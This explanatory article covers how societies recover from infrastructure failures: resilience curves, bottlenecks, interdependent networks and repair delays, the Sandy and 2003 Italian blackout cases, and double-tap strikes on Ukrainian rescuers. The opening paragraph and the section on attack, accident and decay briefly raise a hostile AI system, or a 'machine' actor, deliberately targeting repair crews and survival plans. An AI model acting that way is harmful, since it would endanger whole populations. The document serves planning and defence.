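# Attacks on a Society's Ability to Recover

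## What recovery capacity is and how it differs from damage

Recovery capacity is the people, parts, tools, information and authority that a society needs to restore a service after it has failed. The related term "response capacity" means the people, equipment and organisation that limit harm in the first hours and days of an emergency. Both matter whenever electricity, water, telephones or hospitals stop working, because the harm depends on how long people go without them as well as on how much broke. Engineers and disaster planners have studied the subject mainly through storms and earthquakes. In war, an enemy can also attack rescuers and repair crews as well as the things they look after, and people who work on AI safety have begun to ask whether a hostile AI system could do the same.

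Two events that do the same damage can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how quickly the damage is repaired. Suppose a storm breaks 100 village water pumps and crews repair ten a day. Repairs take ten days, the average pump is out of service for five, and the villages lose 500 pump-days of water. If an identical storm breaks 100 pumps in a region with half as many mechanics, who repair five a day, repairs take 20 days, the average pump is out of service for ten, and the villages lose 1,000 pump-days.

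If *N* units fail and crews repair *r* of them a day at a steady rate, the total loss is *N*²/2*r* unit-days. Halving the repair rate therefore doubles the loss, as does raising the number of broken pumps from 100 to about 141. If crews can repair ten pumps a day but start five days late, the loss from 100 broken pumps also doubles, to 1,000 pump-days.

Real storms differ in much the same way. Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues (2025), in *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system*, compared nine storms using a power company's outage logs and crew records. Three of the nine were of similar size:

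| Storm | Outages | Customers cut off | Crew-hours worked | Customer-hours lost | Hours lost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,126 | 107,578 | 49,549 | 370,417 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1,267 | 128,132 | 42,399 | 282,653 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1,129 | 111,156 | 49,443 | 576,270 | 5.2 |

Storms 2 and 9 caused almost the same number of outages and took almost the same number of crew-hours, yet customers lost 56% more hours of power in storm 9. Storm 3 caused the most outages of the three, but customers lost about half as many hours of power as in storm 9. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between storms 2 and 9 to how quickly crews restored supply. It is harder to say why crews were quicker in storm 2, because a count of outages is a rough measure of damage (one outage may be a blown fuse and another a mile of fallen poles), and the paper mentions difficult terrain, scattered faults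 and bad forecasts among the things that slow crews down.

Recovery time also depends partly on damage. In *Defining Resilience*, SPUR, a San Francisco policy organisation, says that the cost of a disaster depends strongly on how long recovery takes. It lists damage to buildings among the factors that determine that time, along with working utilities and usable housing.

### The resilience curve

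Engineers usually draw all this as a resilience curve, which plots the level of service against time. The line runs along at 100%, drops when the disaster strikes and climbs back as repairs proceed. The idea goes back to Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, who wrote *Q*(*t*) for the quality of service at time *t* and measured the loss as the area between the curve and the 100% line:

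loss = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, from the moment of the disaster to full recovery.

If service drops at once and returns at a steady rate, the area is a triangle. The first storm's triangle is 100 pumps high and ten days long, so its area is again 500 pump-days. Later researchers have taken other measures from the same curve. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts them into magnitude (how far service fell), duration, rate, and the integral (the area). The curve is still the standard tool. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) found that most measures of a whole system's resilience draw on it.

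Bruneau and colleagues also named four properties that make a community resilient. Robustness is the ability to withstand a given stress without losing function, so that the storm breaks 60 pumps instead of 100. Redundancy is having substitutes, such as a second well. Resourcefulness is the ability to identify problems, set priorities, and mobilize people and materials. Rapidity is how quickly people restore the service.

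Robustness shows up on the curve as a shallow drop and rapidity as a steep climb. Resourcefulness is harder to see, though rapidity often depends on it. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a tree bringing down a power line. The company should send someone to guard the wire, then a tree crew, then a construction crew. If the dispatcher sends the construction crew first, the company pays it for hours of waiting. Recovery capacity consists largely of resourcefulness and rapidity, but it also includes some redundancy, such as a spare pump in a warehouse.

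The curve has two weaknesses that matter here. First, real events are messier than the triangle. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) reports that failures and repairs routinely overlap in actual grid data, so the curve at any moment is total repairs so far minus total failures so far. A flat stretch may mean that nobody is working, or that crews are repairing things as fast as the storm breaks them. The paper proposes tracking failures and repairs separately. Second, researchers have studied few real curves. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) reports that most quantitative work has relied on simulated scenarios.

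The other, more fundamental weakness is that the curve records service, and a society can lose recovery capacity without losing any service. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, give the example of a storm that destroys only a spare power line. Customers notice nothing and the curve stays flat, but the grid has less in reserve for the next storm, and its operators may not realise it. Halekotte and colleagues therefore criticise Bruneau's group for defining resilience as an ability and then measuring it with the curve of a single event. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) would replace the name "resilience curve" with "performance curve".

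The criticism is serious for attacks on recovery, because the loss of spare parts or trained crews would not show on the curve until something else failed. Halekotte and colleagues accept that such a capacity cannot be observed directly. They propose inferring it, either from the curves of many different events or from features that people can inspect at any time. They acknowledge that an index built from such features is only an estimate, since nobody knows how much weight to give each one.

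### Single points of failure, bottlenecks and common causes

Some losses hurt recovery far more than others. Engineers call a part a single point of failure if losing it stops the whole process because nothing can replace it in time, such as the only key to a locked car. An engine on a two-engined airliner is not a single point of failure, because the plane can fly and land on the other (*Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, 2014).

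Definitions of a single point of failure vary. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) excludes any part whose loss can be offset by "redundancy or alternative operational procedure". By that standard, a shop's card reader is not a single point of failure if the staff can take cash. The *single-point failure* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, does not mention workarounds. *Single Point of Failure*, a definition from NENA, the American emergency-number association, requires only that the failure bring down more than half the system. Two organisations that each report "no single points of failure" may therefore have checked for different things.

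A bottleneck is a part that limits the speed of recovery without stopping it. In the pump example, it sets *r*. If the region has plenty of mechanics but only one truck, hiring more mechanics doesn't raise *r*. Pandey and colleagues found signs of this kind of saturation. Repairs after one small storm with 216 outages took about 148 crew-hours per outage, compared with 33 in storm 3, and they concluded that extra crews did not always speed up the work. Losing a single point of failure reduces *r* to zero. With all 100 pumps idle, the villages lose another 100 pump-days every day until someone finds a replacement.

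Common-cause failure is the loss of several supposedly independent parts to one event. A spare car key on the same ring as the original is no help if the ring falls down a drain. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. For example, if two pumps each fail independently on one occasion in 100, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. Add a shared cause that knocks out both on one occasion in 1,000, and the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, which the second pump does not protect against.

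Ordinary problems can make all the spares fail at once. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, lists temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance as causes, alongside impact. The remedy is to make the spares differ in whatever might disable them all, such as their location, manufacturer or maintenance crew.

Common-cause failure is easy to confuse with cascading failure, in which one breakdown causes the next. A flood that disables two pumps directly is a common cause, but if it disables a generator and the pumps then lose power, the failure is a cascade. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024), like many other works, warns that damage to one system can spread to others in this way. The same dependence can also delay repairs, which is called recovery coupling.

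### How long people can wait

Whether something is a single point of failure depends largely on whether it can be replaced "in time", meaning before its loss harms people. A pump that takes a month to replace is critical to a town with three days of water in its tank, because the town would then go 27 days without water. The same pump in an ornamental fountain isn't critical, because nobody would be harmed during the month it took to replace.

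*Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, a study of the carmaker Ford by Simchi-Levi and colleagues, makes this comparison precise with two quantities. The time to recover is how long a supplier's site needs to regain full function, and the time to survive is how long the company can keep going without that site. The company is in trouble if the time to recover is longer than the time to survive. Substitutes can shorten the time to recover. The trade publication SCDigest explains that if another plant can make up the volume within a few weeks by adding a second shift, the time to recover is those few weeks, whatever the state of the original factory.

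SCDigest reports that some of Ford's supplier sites could have stayed shut for many months, in some cases almost a year, before production suffered. But MIT News reports that the highest risk came from 2% of suppliers. Price is evidently a poor guide to what a recovery will need, since MIT News also reports that lacking some cheap components would have done great financial harm.

The method's developers found one weakness in it. According to the Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, suppliers tended to be optimistic about their recovery times, knowing that the manufacturer would not accept a long one. The time to survive is less prone to this bias because a company can calculate it from its own stocks. The method has also passed at least one public test. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used its concepts to predict that factories in the United States and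 Europe would start to run out of parts in mid-March. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) recounts that press reports of widespread shutdowns followed in the week of 16 March.

The area under the curve also fails to show how long each household waits. A hundred households without water for one day and ten households without it for ten days both come to 100 household-days, but only the ten households are in danger. An estimate of harm therefore needs both the total loss and the point at which waiting becomes dangerous. Defenders can shorten the repair, for instance by keeping a spare pump, or lengthen the wait that people can bear, for instance by installing a bigger tank.

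### Prevention, response and resilience

All these measures take effect after something has gone wrong. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) place such measures within three layers of defence, which they credit for how few harmful events come close to wiping out humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

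They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience then fails too. Halving any factor halves *p*, so they advise a well-funded defender to spend on reducing all three.

An attack on recovery raises *g* or *e* without changing *c*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come close to describing one when they write that a process that does large global damage "must impede this response" or else have too much momentum for anyone to stop. Stopping rescuers and the first repair crews from working weakens response, which raises *g*. Destroying the means to rebuild weakens resilience, which raises *e*. Some losses would do both, which is worse because doubling both *g* and *e* multiplies *p* by four. The paper does not address interactions between the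 layers, and it lists this as a limitation.

The scheme needs care when applied to something as small as a blackout or a regional war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that their terms differ from United Nations usage, in which "response" means emergency services and public assistance during and just after a disaster. They use it for any step that stops a catastrophe from going global, including work done years ahead. By "resilience" they usually mean the survival of the species, whereas Bruneau's group was thinking of a city after an earthquake. The logic of the layers still applies to smaller disasters, as does some of the practical advice, such as not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

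### Attack, accident and decay

Recovery capacity can be missing for three reasons. Someone may have attacked it on purpose, as in a double-tap strike, which hits the same place again after rescuers arrive. It may have been lost incidentally in wider damage, as when an earthquake brings down the fire station along with the houses. Or it may have decayed without any attack. In the pump example, all three have the same effect on *r*, and the villagers wait just as long.

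Storms and earthquakes reveal weaknesses in a society's ability to recover and show how much harm those weaknesses cause. Unlike a storm, an attacker can deliberately target the spare parts needed for repairs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that an actor intent on leaving no survivors, whether human or machine, could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. An attacker could therefore be worse than a storm of the same size, but records of past disasters cannot show whether any attacker has the knowledge or reach to do this.

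An attack may disable recovery or safety measures unintentionally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at a different airport had sent extra planes there, and the crowding prevented the usual safeguard of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Decay is the least visible of the three. Halekotte and colleagues stress that people must constantly train and maintain a capacity to have it when they need it, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that growing specialisation and global interdependence may be eroding resilience without any conspicuous event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on recording common-cause failures covers such hidden losses by including parts with defects that would have made them fail if they had been needed, as well as parts that have failed. A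 backup pump with a seized bearing counts even if the main pump has never stopped, and engineers have to switch the backup on to find the fault.

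## How damage to one system slows the repair of another

Electricity, roads, telephones, water and fuel all depend on one another, so damage to several of them at once can slow repairs to each. For example, a flooded road can stop a truck from delivering a spare pump to a village. Most theoretical work on this dependence has studied how a failure in one system causes failures in another, rather than how it slows repairs.

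### Failures that spread between networks

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues set out the model that started much of this work in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, and each computer one particular power station. Links join the parts of each network at random, and a part works only while it has a path to the network's main body.

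If some power stations fail, the computers that rely on them stop, and so do other computers that were connected to the main body of the network only through those. The power stations that needed these computers then stop as well. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until they stop spreading or nothing is left. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of one failed power station that leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

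Coupling makes the networks much more fragile. If each part has four links on average, a single random network keeps a working main body until about 75% of its parts have failed. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two coupled networks of the same kind collapse after a random loss of about 39%. The working share of each network then drops suddenly from about 31% to almost nothing.

The researchers also found that well-connected hubs, which make a single network sturdier against random failures, can weaken a coupled pair. A random failure will probably miss the hubs, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected part of the other network and fail when that part is cut off. A network with a few big hubs also has more of these poorly connected parts than one with the same average number of links spread more evenly, and they are easy to cut off.

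This model doesn't include repair. Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, added crews who start work as soon as the failures begin to spread. The crews fix failed parts with a set probability, but only parts right next to the working main body in both networks. This is fairly realistic, since crews can bring equipment in more easily over roads that still work, and a repaired part with no working neighbours would fail again at once. The crews stop the cascade and restore everything if the probability of repair is above a critical value, which depends on the initial damage. Otherwise, the whole system collapses. However, the crews in their model work equally well no matter how much of the system is down.

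### How good the evidence for such chains is

The main objection to the older model is that researchers have observed few such chains. In *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, Danziger and Barabási (2022) accept that failures cascade within power grids, and that power failures stop telephones and some trains. But failures in telephone and transit networks rarely cause power failures, so the chain usually breaks before it returns to the grid. After a decade of research, they write, there is still no convincing evidence that cascades in the grid set off cascades in other infrastructure.

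Most of the research could not have supplied that evidence, because it used invented networks. *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (Mahabadi, Varga and Dolan, 2021) reviewed 31 studies that applied this kind of mathematics to linked infrastructure. Only two built their networks from real data. Only one allowed for one-way links, although these are common (a water pump needs the grid, for example, but not the reverse). The review left out models of a single type of infrastructure, some of which may be more realistic.

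The rule that a part fails as soon as the part it depends on fails is too strict for any site with a battery or a generator, and many important sites have one. A chain of failures across several systems may still be possible. It may be too rare to have happened yet, or investigators may have missed it.

### A model of slower repair

Danziger and Barabási's model of recovery coupling keeps the two networks but changes the link between them, so that damage to one slows repairs to the other instead of causing it to fail. For example, a blocked road delays the crew who would fix a power line.

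Their starting point is one network on its own. Working parts break at a constant rate *δ*, and crews repair broken parts at a constant rate *ρ*. If *f* is the share of parts that are broken, then

d*f*/d*t* = *δ*(1 − *f*) − *ρf*.

The first term is new damage and the second is repairs. The broken share stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

*f* = 1/(1 + *ρ*/*δ*).

For example, if 0.1% of a network's working parts break each day and crews repair 9.9% of its broken parts each day, the ratio *ρ*/*δ* is 99, so *f* is 1/100, or 1%. In a network of 10,000 parts, 100 would then be broken. Crews would repair 9.9 of them a day, matching the 9.9 daily failures among the 9,900 working parts.

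In the earlier pump example, crews repaired the same number of pumps each day. Here the number of repairs rises in proportion to the number of broken parts, which is a reasonable assumption only while the company has spare crews.

The next step is to let the repair rate depend on a second network that supports the first, such as the roads. Danziger and Barabási multiply *ρ* by

1 − *α*(1 − *y*),

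where *y* is the share of the supporting network that still works near the fault, and *α* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the crews rely on it. If *α* is 0.8 and half the nearby roads are closed, the factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Crews work at 60% of their normal speed, the ratio falls from 99 to 59.4, and the broken share rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

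| *α* | Supporting network still working | Repair speed | Share of parts broken in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% of normal | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0% | none | 100% |

When *α* is below 1, the supporting network is a bottleneck for repairs. When *α* is exactly 1, it is a single point of failure, because crews can't repair anything once the whole network is down, and ordinary wear eventually breaks everything else.

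The small rise from 1% to 1.7% applies to a network that suffers only its usual daily damage. The harm is greater after a storm, when crews face a large backlog. At 60% of normal speed, they take about two-thirds longer to clear it, and the total loss of service on the resilience curve grows by the same proportion.

The formula is least reliable when the supporting network is mostly down. Nobody knows the true relation between road closures and repair speed, so Danziger and Barabási approximated it with a straight line that fits best when nearly all the roads are open. Crews might manage well with half the roads closed, then stop when the last good route closes. The model's best-known prediction depends most on what happens under heavy damage.

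### When each system waits for the other

Roads and telephones need repair too, and their repair crews need electricity. Danziger and Barabási therefore made the repair of each network depend on the other. To make the problem solvable, they studied a symmetric case in which both networks have the same structure, damage rate, repair rate and *α*.

A single network has only one long-run state. However badly a storm damages it, crews eventually bring it back to the same small share of broken parts. Two networks that depend on each other for repairs can have two long-run states. In one, nearly everything works and the pair recovers from small disturbances much as a single network would. In the other, both networks have failed completely, and crews cannot repair either one without the other, which Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22".

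The pair of systems recovers from a disturbance below a threshold size but stays down after a larger one, even if crews normally work fast and parts rarely break. Keeping a damaged pair running is therefore easier than restarting one that has failed. Scattered working parts do not help much in this calculation, because support reaches the crews only through the largest connected piece of each network. The pair is more likely to cross the threshold when one event, such as a flood or hurricane, damages both networks.

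This state comes from equations for a symmetric case, and nobody has observed a national collapse of this kind. Danziger and Barabási report similar results when the two networks differ, but those also come from the model. Real countries can bring in crews, fuel and generators from outside, which the model does not allow for. Operators have also restarted whole national grids, as they did in Spain and Portugal after the 2025 blackout.

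The prediction also depends heavily on *α*. In the example with a ratio of 99 and *α* of 0.8, the two systems could not get stuck. Even with both entirely down, crews would work at 20% of normal speed, fast enough to bring the broken share down towards 4.8%. By then most of the support would be back and repairs would speed up. The pair could stay down at that ratio only if *α* were very close to 1, meaning that crews could do almost nothing without help from the other system.

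That suggests making sure that crews can do some work without the supporting system. Radios that do not need the telephone network, a store of fuel and a few portable generators all reduce *α*. They do not have to replace the supporting system completely, because even a crew that works slowly can start the recovery.

### Evidence from power cuts

Many American power companies publish live maps of their outages. Danziger and Barabási wrote software that copied these maps several times an hour. In 2019 it recorded the location, start time and repair time of over 5 million outages. The researchers then counted outages and repairs in each two-hour window.

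For most companies, repairs rose in proportion to outages about 95% of the time, as the model of a single network predicts, but they fell below that proportion during large disruptions. In July 2019, for example, a line of windstorms in the northern Midwest caused over 55,000 outages, and customers lost more than 60 million hours of electricity. Among the 30 companies with the most outages, repairs fell short in a similar way whenever there were very many outages.

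An earlier draft, Danziger and Barabási (2020), *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, claimed that all large events fall on a single curve, while the published version claims only that they behave similarly. The published version also reports that simulated networks reproduce the shape of the data when *α* is 1 but not when it is lower. This is weak evidence that real crews depend completely on other systems, because the simulation used two random networks that support each other, and because other things, most obviously a shortage of crews, can also slow repairs.

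The researchers used Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded the Houston area in September 2019, to separate the two explanations. They reasoned that if the company had run out of crews, repairs should have slowed everywhere, whereas closed roads should have slowed repairs mainly nearby. They found the second pattern. Within ten hours, crews had fixed more than 95% of the outages over 30 km from a flooded road, but only 60% of those within 5 km of one.

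Two further comparisons support the reading that flooded roads slowed repairs. Away from the floods, crews worked as fast during the storm as they had in the area over the previous 60 days. Near the flooded roads, the number of repairs fell as damage increased. If the only problem had been too few crews, repairs should have levelled off at the crews' maximum capacity.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of road access. Water that closes a road also gets into electrical equipment, so faults near flooded roads may have been harder or more dangerous to fix even where a truck could reach them. A company short of crews might also send them to dry areas first, where each could fix more faults in a day. Danziger and Barabási acknowledge that they used distance from a flooded road as a stand-in for the effect of closing it. Flooded roads also caused only minor delays in one part of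 the area but severe ones elsewhere. Better detours might explain the difference, but the study did not test this.

### What held up repairs after Hurricane Sandy

Outage maps reveal that repairs were slow without revealing what the crews were waiting for. For that, the best source is a study of Hurricane Sandy, which at its peak left about 2.1 million customers without power in New York and 2.6 million in New Jersey in 2012. Sharkey, Nurre and colleagues, in *Identification and Classification of Restoration Interdependencies in the Wake of Hurricane Sandy*, searched three months of local newspapers for cases in which repair work in one system affected repair work in another. From 175 articles they took 331 promising quotations, and 96 of these described such a case. They sorted the 96 into five classes:

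| Type of dependence | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One task cannot start until another is finished | 48 | Subway staff could not run test trains until the power was back |
| One task goes slowly until another is finished | 8 | Electricity shortages slowed the pumping of subway tunnels |
| Either of two tasks will do | 20 | A petrol station could reopen with grid power or with a generator |
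| A new task appears if another is late | 11 | Someone had to refuel a phone mast's generator if grid power was not back in time |
| Two tasks need the same supplies | 9 | Ambulances and power crews both needed fuel |

Danziger and Barabási cite this study for "at least 85 incidents". The study's manuscript gives 96, but that is a count of quotations, and several newspapers may have described the same incident.

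Half the reports belong to the first class, in which work could not begin at all. This corresponds to an *α* of 1 in the model, at least for that task, and the second class corresponds to an *α* between 0 and 1. The model leaves out competition for fuel and generators, which is an important omission because such competition can delay otherwise unrelated repairs.

Roads and power also depended on each other. Some flooded roads had drainage pumps that needed electricity, while power crews needed those roads to reach the damage. Each repair had to wait for the other, as in the model, but on a single road a portable generator could end the wait. Damage to houses also delayed the return of power. In flooded neighbourhoods the power company could not switch the supply back on until someone had inspected or disconnected the wiring in each home.

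The counts are a poor guide to how common each type was. Reporters write about delays that people notice, but rarely about tasks that went smoothly because the power was on. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that they missed many cases in which someone brought in a generator or refuelled one. They set out only to establish that each dependence existed, not to measure how many hours it added.

They propose that the organisations involved share their repair plans. They think full coordination is unlikely because so many companies and public agencies control their own crews. But a crew that knows a neighbourhood is still waiting for inspections can go to another instead of standing idle. Similarly, if the subway has two flooded stations and one generator, managers who know which station will get grid power first can send the generator to the other.

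Sharkey and colleagues estimated the effect of restoring New York City's electricity 15 minutes earlier throughout the week after the storm. If half the extra electricity had gone to homes, households would have gained about 1.4 million customer-hours of power. Restoring it 30 minutes earlier would have gained them about 2.2 million. Nobody has measured how many minutes shared plans would save.

Some links between systems are harder to plan around because they depend on what people do. Xue, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Post-disaster Recovery with Agent-based Modeling in Multilayer Socio-physical Networks*, simulated five Texas counties after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, with 43,147 residents' homes and 90,513 shops and other places to visit. In the simulation, the return of residents, the reopening of businesses and repairs to water and sewers affected one another, and faster infrastructure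 repairs helped the wider recovery. The model crudely treats each county's whole water and sewer system as a single point, but it includes residents and businesses, which the simpler models omit.

### The 2003 Italian blackout

The older and newer models give competing explanations of the blackout of September 2003, when a tree fell on a power line in Switzerland and the failures that followed left 53 million people without electricity, most of them in Italy. Researchers have often used this blackout to illustrate how failures spread between power and communication networks. Di Muro and colleagues mention it as one of the events that prompted research into linked networks.

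Danziger and Barabási read the sequence differently. They argue that overloaded lines brought down the grid, and that this kind of cascade can happen without a failure in a second network. The loss of communications mattered afterwards, because operators needed to talk to one another to restore power. On this account, it made the blackout longer but not larger. Their discussion is short, relies on an earlier analysis, and does not estimate how many hours the loss of communications added. If they are right, though, the standard example of failures spreading between systems is better evidence for recovery coupling than for the spread of failures.

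The two readings also lead to different precautions. Engineers might loosen the links between the grid and its communications to stop a failure from spreading. They would shorten a blackout by giving operators a way to talk that works without grid power, a precaution that is worthwhile under either reading.

### Links that reduce risk

Danziger and Barabási note that some interdependencies reduce cascading, so having as few links as possible between systems is not always best. They cite a 2017 paper by Korkali and colleagues whose title refers to reducing the risk by *increasing* interdependence. A communication link is a plausible example. It gives the grid one more thing that can fail, but it also lets operators see a problem and act before it spreads.

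How fragile a system is depends on how its links are arranged as well as how many it has. Mahabadi and colleagues describe studies in which linked networks became sturdier when well-connected parts depended on other well-connected parts, or when the same pairs of places had direct links in every network. Di Muro and colleagues mention work in which backing up the best-connected parts helped. These results come from simplified networks, so the limits described above apply.

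According to the Sandy reports, tankers could bring in fuel once workers had cleared and repaired the ports, or trucks could bring it from other states. Trucking made the fuel companies depend on roads as well, but it also gave them a substitute for the damaged ports. A second route helps if either one is enough by itself, but it can add delay if the repair needs both.

### Why a fixed list of vital parts can mislead

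If a road's importance depends on which power lines are down, planners cannot rank roads permanently. The same problem arises even within a single system. In his talk *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, Alderson (2024), an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, drew on a result he published with three colleagues in 2013. They found that a system may have no fixed "most vital" component, because how much a component matters depends on what else has failed. The component whose loss would do the most harm by itself is not necessarily one of the two whose joint loss would do the most harm.

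A town with two bridges is a simple case of this dependence. If one bridge closes, drivers use the other and lose a few minutes, so a priority list that scores each bridge separately would put both near the bottom. But if both close, the town is cut off. Such lists can still be a reasonable rough guide where parts have little effect on one another, but this is seldom true of repairs after a disaster.

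The United States has kept a list of its highest-priority infrastructure for years, and auditors have criticised it repeatedly. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had changed the criteria for the list without working out the effect of the changes or validating its approach. In 2022 nearly all the federal and state officials who spoke to GAO questioned whether the programme was relevant or useful. One complaint was that the programme did not consider the most common threats, such as cyberattacks.

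The agency that runs the programme has begun to shift its attention from protecting a set of assets to maintaining critical functions, such as supplying water. This fits the research better, because people need water, whichever pump it comes from. Planners still have to use judgement. Alderson warns that engineers define vulnerability in several ways, each with its own assumptions, and that these definitions often lead to different conclusions about the same system. But a planner who starts from the water supply has a reason to ask how the repair crew will reach the pump, where the crew will get fuel and how anyone will call them out if the telephones are not working.

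## Emergency workers and their communications

Repair, fire and ambulance crews start late if nobody can reach them by telephone, and people may die waiting for a fire or ambulance crew. These crews and the people who direct them make up much of a society's capacity to respond.

Suppose a kitchen fire in a small town leaves one person with bad burns. A neighbour rings the emergency number, and a call-taker asks where the house is and what has happened. A dispatcher finds the nearest free crews and radios them to send them there. Firefighters get the person out and fight the fire, while an ambulance crew treats the burns. The ambulance crew then takes the patient to hospital and hands them over to the staff.

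| Step | What it needs | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Call | A telephone network and a staffed call centre | A call centre in another region |
| Dispatch | A free crew and a radio link to it | Amateur radio, or a messenger |
| Arrival | A vehicle, fuel, an open road and safe access | A crew from a neighbouring town |
| Rescue and treatment | Trained people, equipment and time at the scene | Volunteers and neighbours |
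| Handover | A hospital with staff, power and a free bed | Another hospital, or a field clinic |

The steps of a rescue happen in order, so losing any one stops the rescue unless a substitute arrives in time. A problem at the last step also delays later rescues. If the hospital has no free bed, the ambulance waits outside with its patient and cannot answer the next call.

### Attacks on rescuers in Ukraine

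The most detailed public record of deliberate damage to this chain comes from Ukraine. In *Calculated Harm*, Hrytsei, Koval and Lakhnech studied Russian attacks on fire and rescue workers from the full-scale invasion in February 2022 to the end of October 2025. They work for Truth Hounds, which documents war crimes. Eight monitors, each covering particular regions, searched official websites, local news, social media and obituaries. The team also interviewed 21 people and obtained statistics from the State Emergency Service, which runs most of Ukraine's fire and rescue work.

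They found 401 incidents in which an attack killed or injured responders, damaged their vehicles or stations, or forced them to stop work. The number rose from 24 in 2022 to 59 in 2023, 103 in 2024 and 215 in the first ten months of 2025. Most incidents (88%) happened near the front line. The official totals for the same period are much higher:

| | Truth Hounds | State Emergency Service |
|---|---|---|
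| Responders killed | 42 | 111 |
| Responders injured | 258 | 550 |
| Vehicles damaged or destroyed | 248 | 617 |
| Damage to buildings | 138 incidents at fire stations | 449 fire stations and other buildings |

Of the 401 incidents, 200 looked like double-tap strikes, or repeat attacks on rescuers. The researchers verified 92 of the 200, which killed 20 responders and injured 108. To verify a case, they had to establish that both attacks hit the same place and that the time between them fitted their definition. They often couldn't, because Ukrainian officials withhold such details for security reasons. An unverified case may therefore still have been a double-tap strike. People near the front also described repeat attacks that neither officials nor the press had reported.

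It is harder to establish that the attackers meant to hit rescuers than that they hit them. In about 60% of the incidents at fire stations, the researchers found no permanent military site within 300 metres. They infer that some stations were themselves the targets, but say that firmer conclusions would need more analysis. Their check would miss soldiers who were only passing through.

The study has other limits. The researchers had hoped to interview many State Emergency Service staff but spoke to only two, because the service said its people were too busy. They relied instead on local and volunteer firefighters, Red Cross workers and witnesses. They also left out alleged Ukrainian attacks on rescuers on the Russian side because they could not verify them, so the study cannot be used to compare the two armies.

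Attacks have continued since the study ended. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media's *How Russian Double-Taps Increasingly Kill Rescuers* reported a notable rise in double-tap strikes that year. One in Kharkiv killed five rescuers in June (Orlova, 2026, *5 Ukrainian Rescuers Killed in Double-Tap Russian Strike on Kharkiv*), and another near Kyiv killed at least two firefighters in November (Zoria, 2026, *A second Russian strike on a blaze near Kyiv killed two firefighters*).

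### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures probably comes from incidents that never reached the news. The State Emergency Service hears directly from its crews, whereas Truth Hounds relied mostly on what others had published. Hrytsei and colleagues think the official figures are closer to the truth but may still be too low.

The official injury count also includes more than 115 people hurt while clearing mines, whom the study left out because mines are not aimed specifically at rescuers. Without them, the official figure falls to about 435, still well above 258.

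The building figures are even harder to compare. Truth Hounds counted 138 incidents, a third of which were repeat damage to a station that had already been hit. The official record lists each damaged building only once, however many times it was hit. The Truth Hounds data therefore covers well under 138 separate fire stations, so the real gap is wider than the table suggests. However, some of the 449 official buildings are not fire stations, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

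Neither count covers paramedics, nurses or hospital doctors in general. The main source for them is the World Health Organization, which had verified 2,504 attacks on health care in Ukraine by July 2025, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2025). That figure includes attacks on hospitals, ambulances and some first responders, so adding it to the 401 would probably count some attacks twice.

### Safer but slower

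Attacks on rescuers became less deadly as they became more common. About 15% of the incidents in 2023 killed a responder, compared with about 3% in 2025. That is roughly nine fatal incidents in 2023 and six in 2025, although the total number of incidents more than tripled. The share of incidents that injured someone fell from almost 35% to 20%.

Hrytsei and colleagues suggest that new safety rules may be part of the reason. Crews now wear helmets and body armour, post a lookout, and leave the scene when they receive a warning. Monitors may also have recorded more minor incidents in later years, such as damage to a parked fire engine. That would lower the share of incidents that were deadly without making anyone safer, but it would not explain a fall in the number of fatal incidents. The safety rules probably did help, though nine and six are too few to support a firm conclusion.

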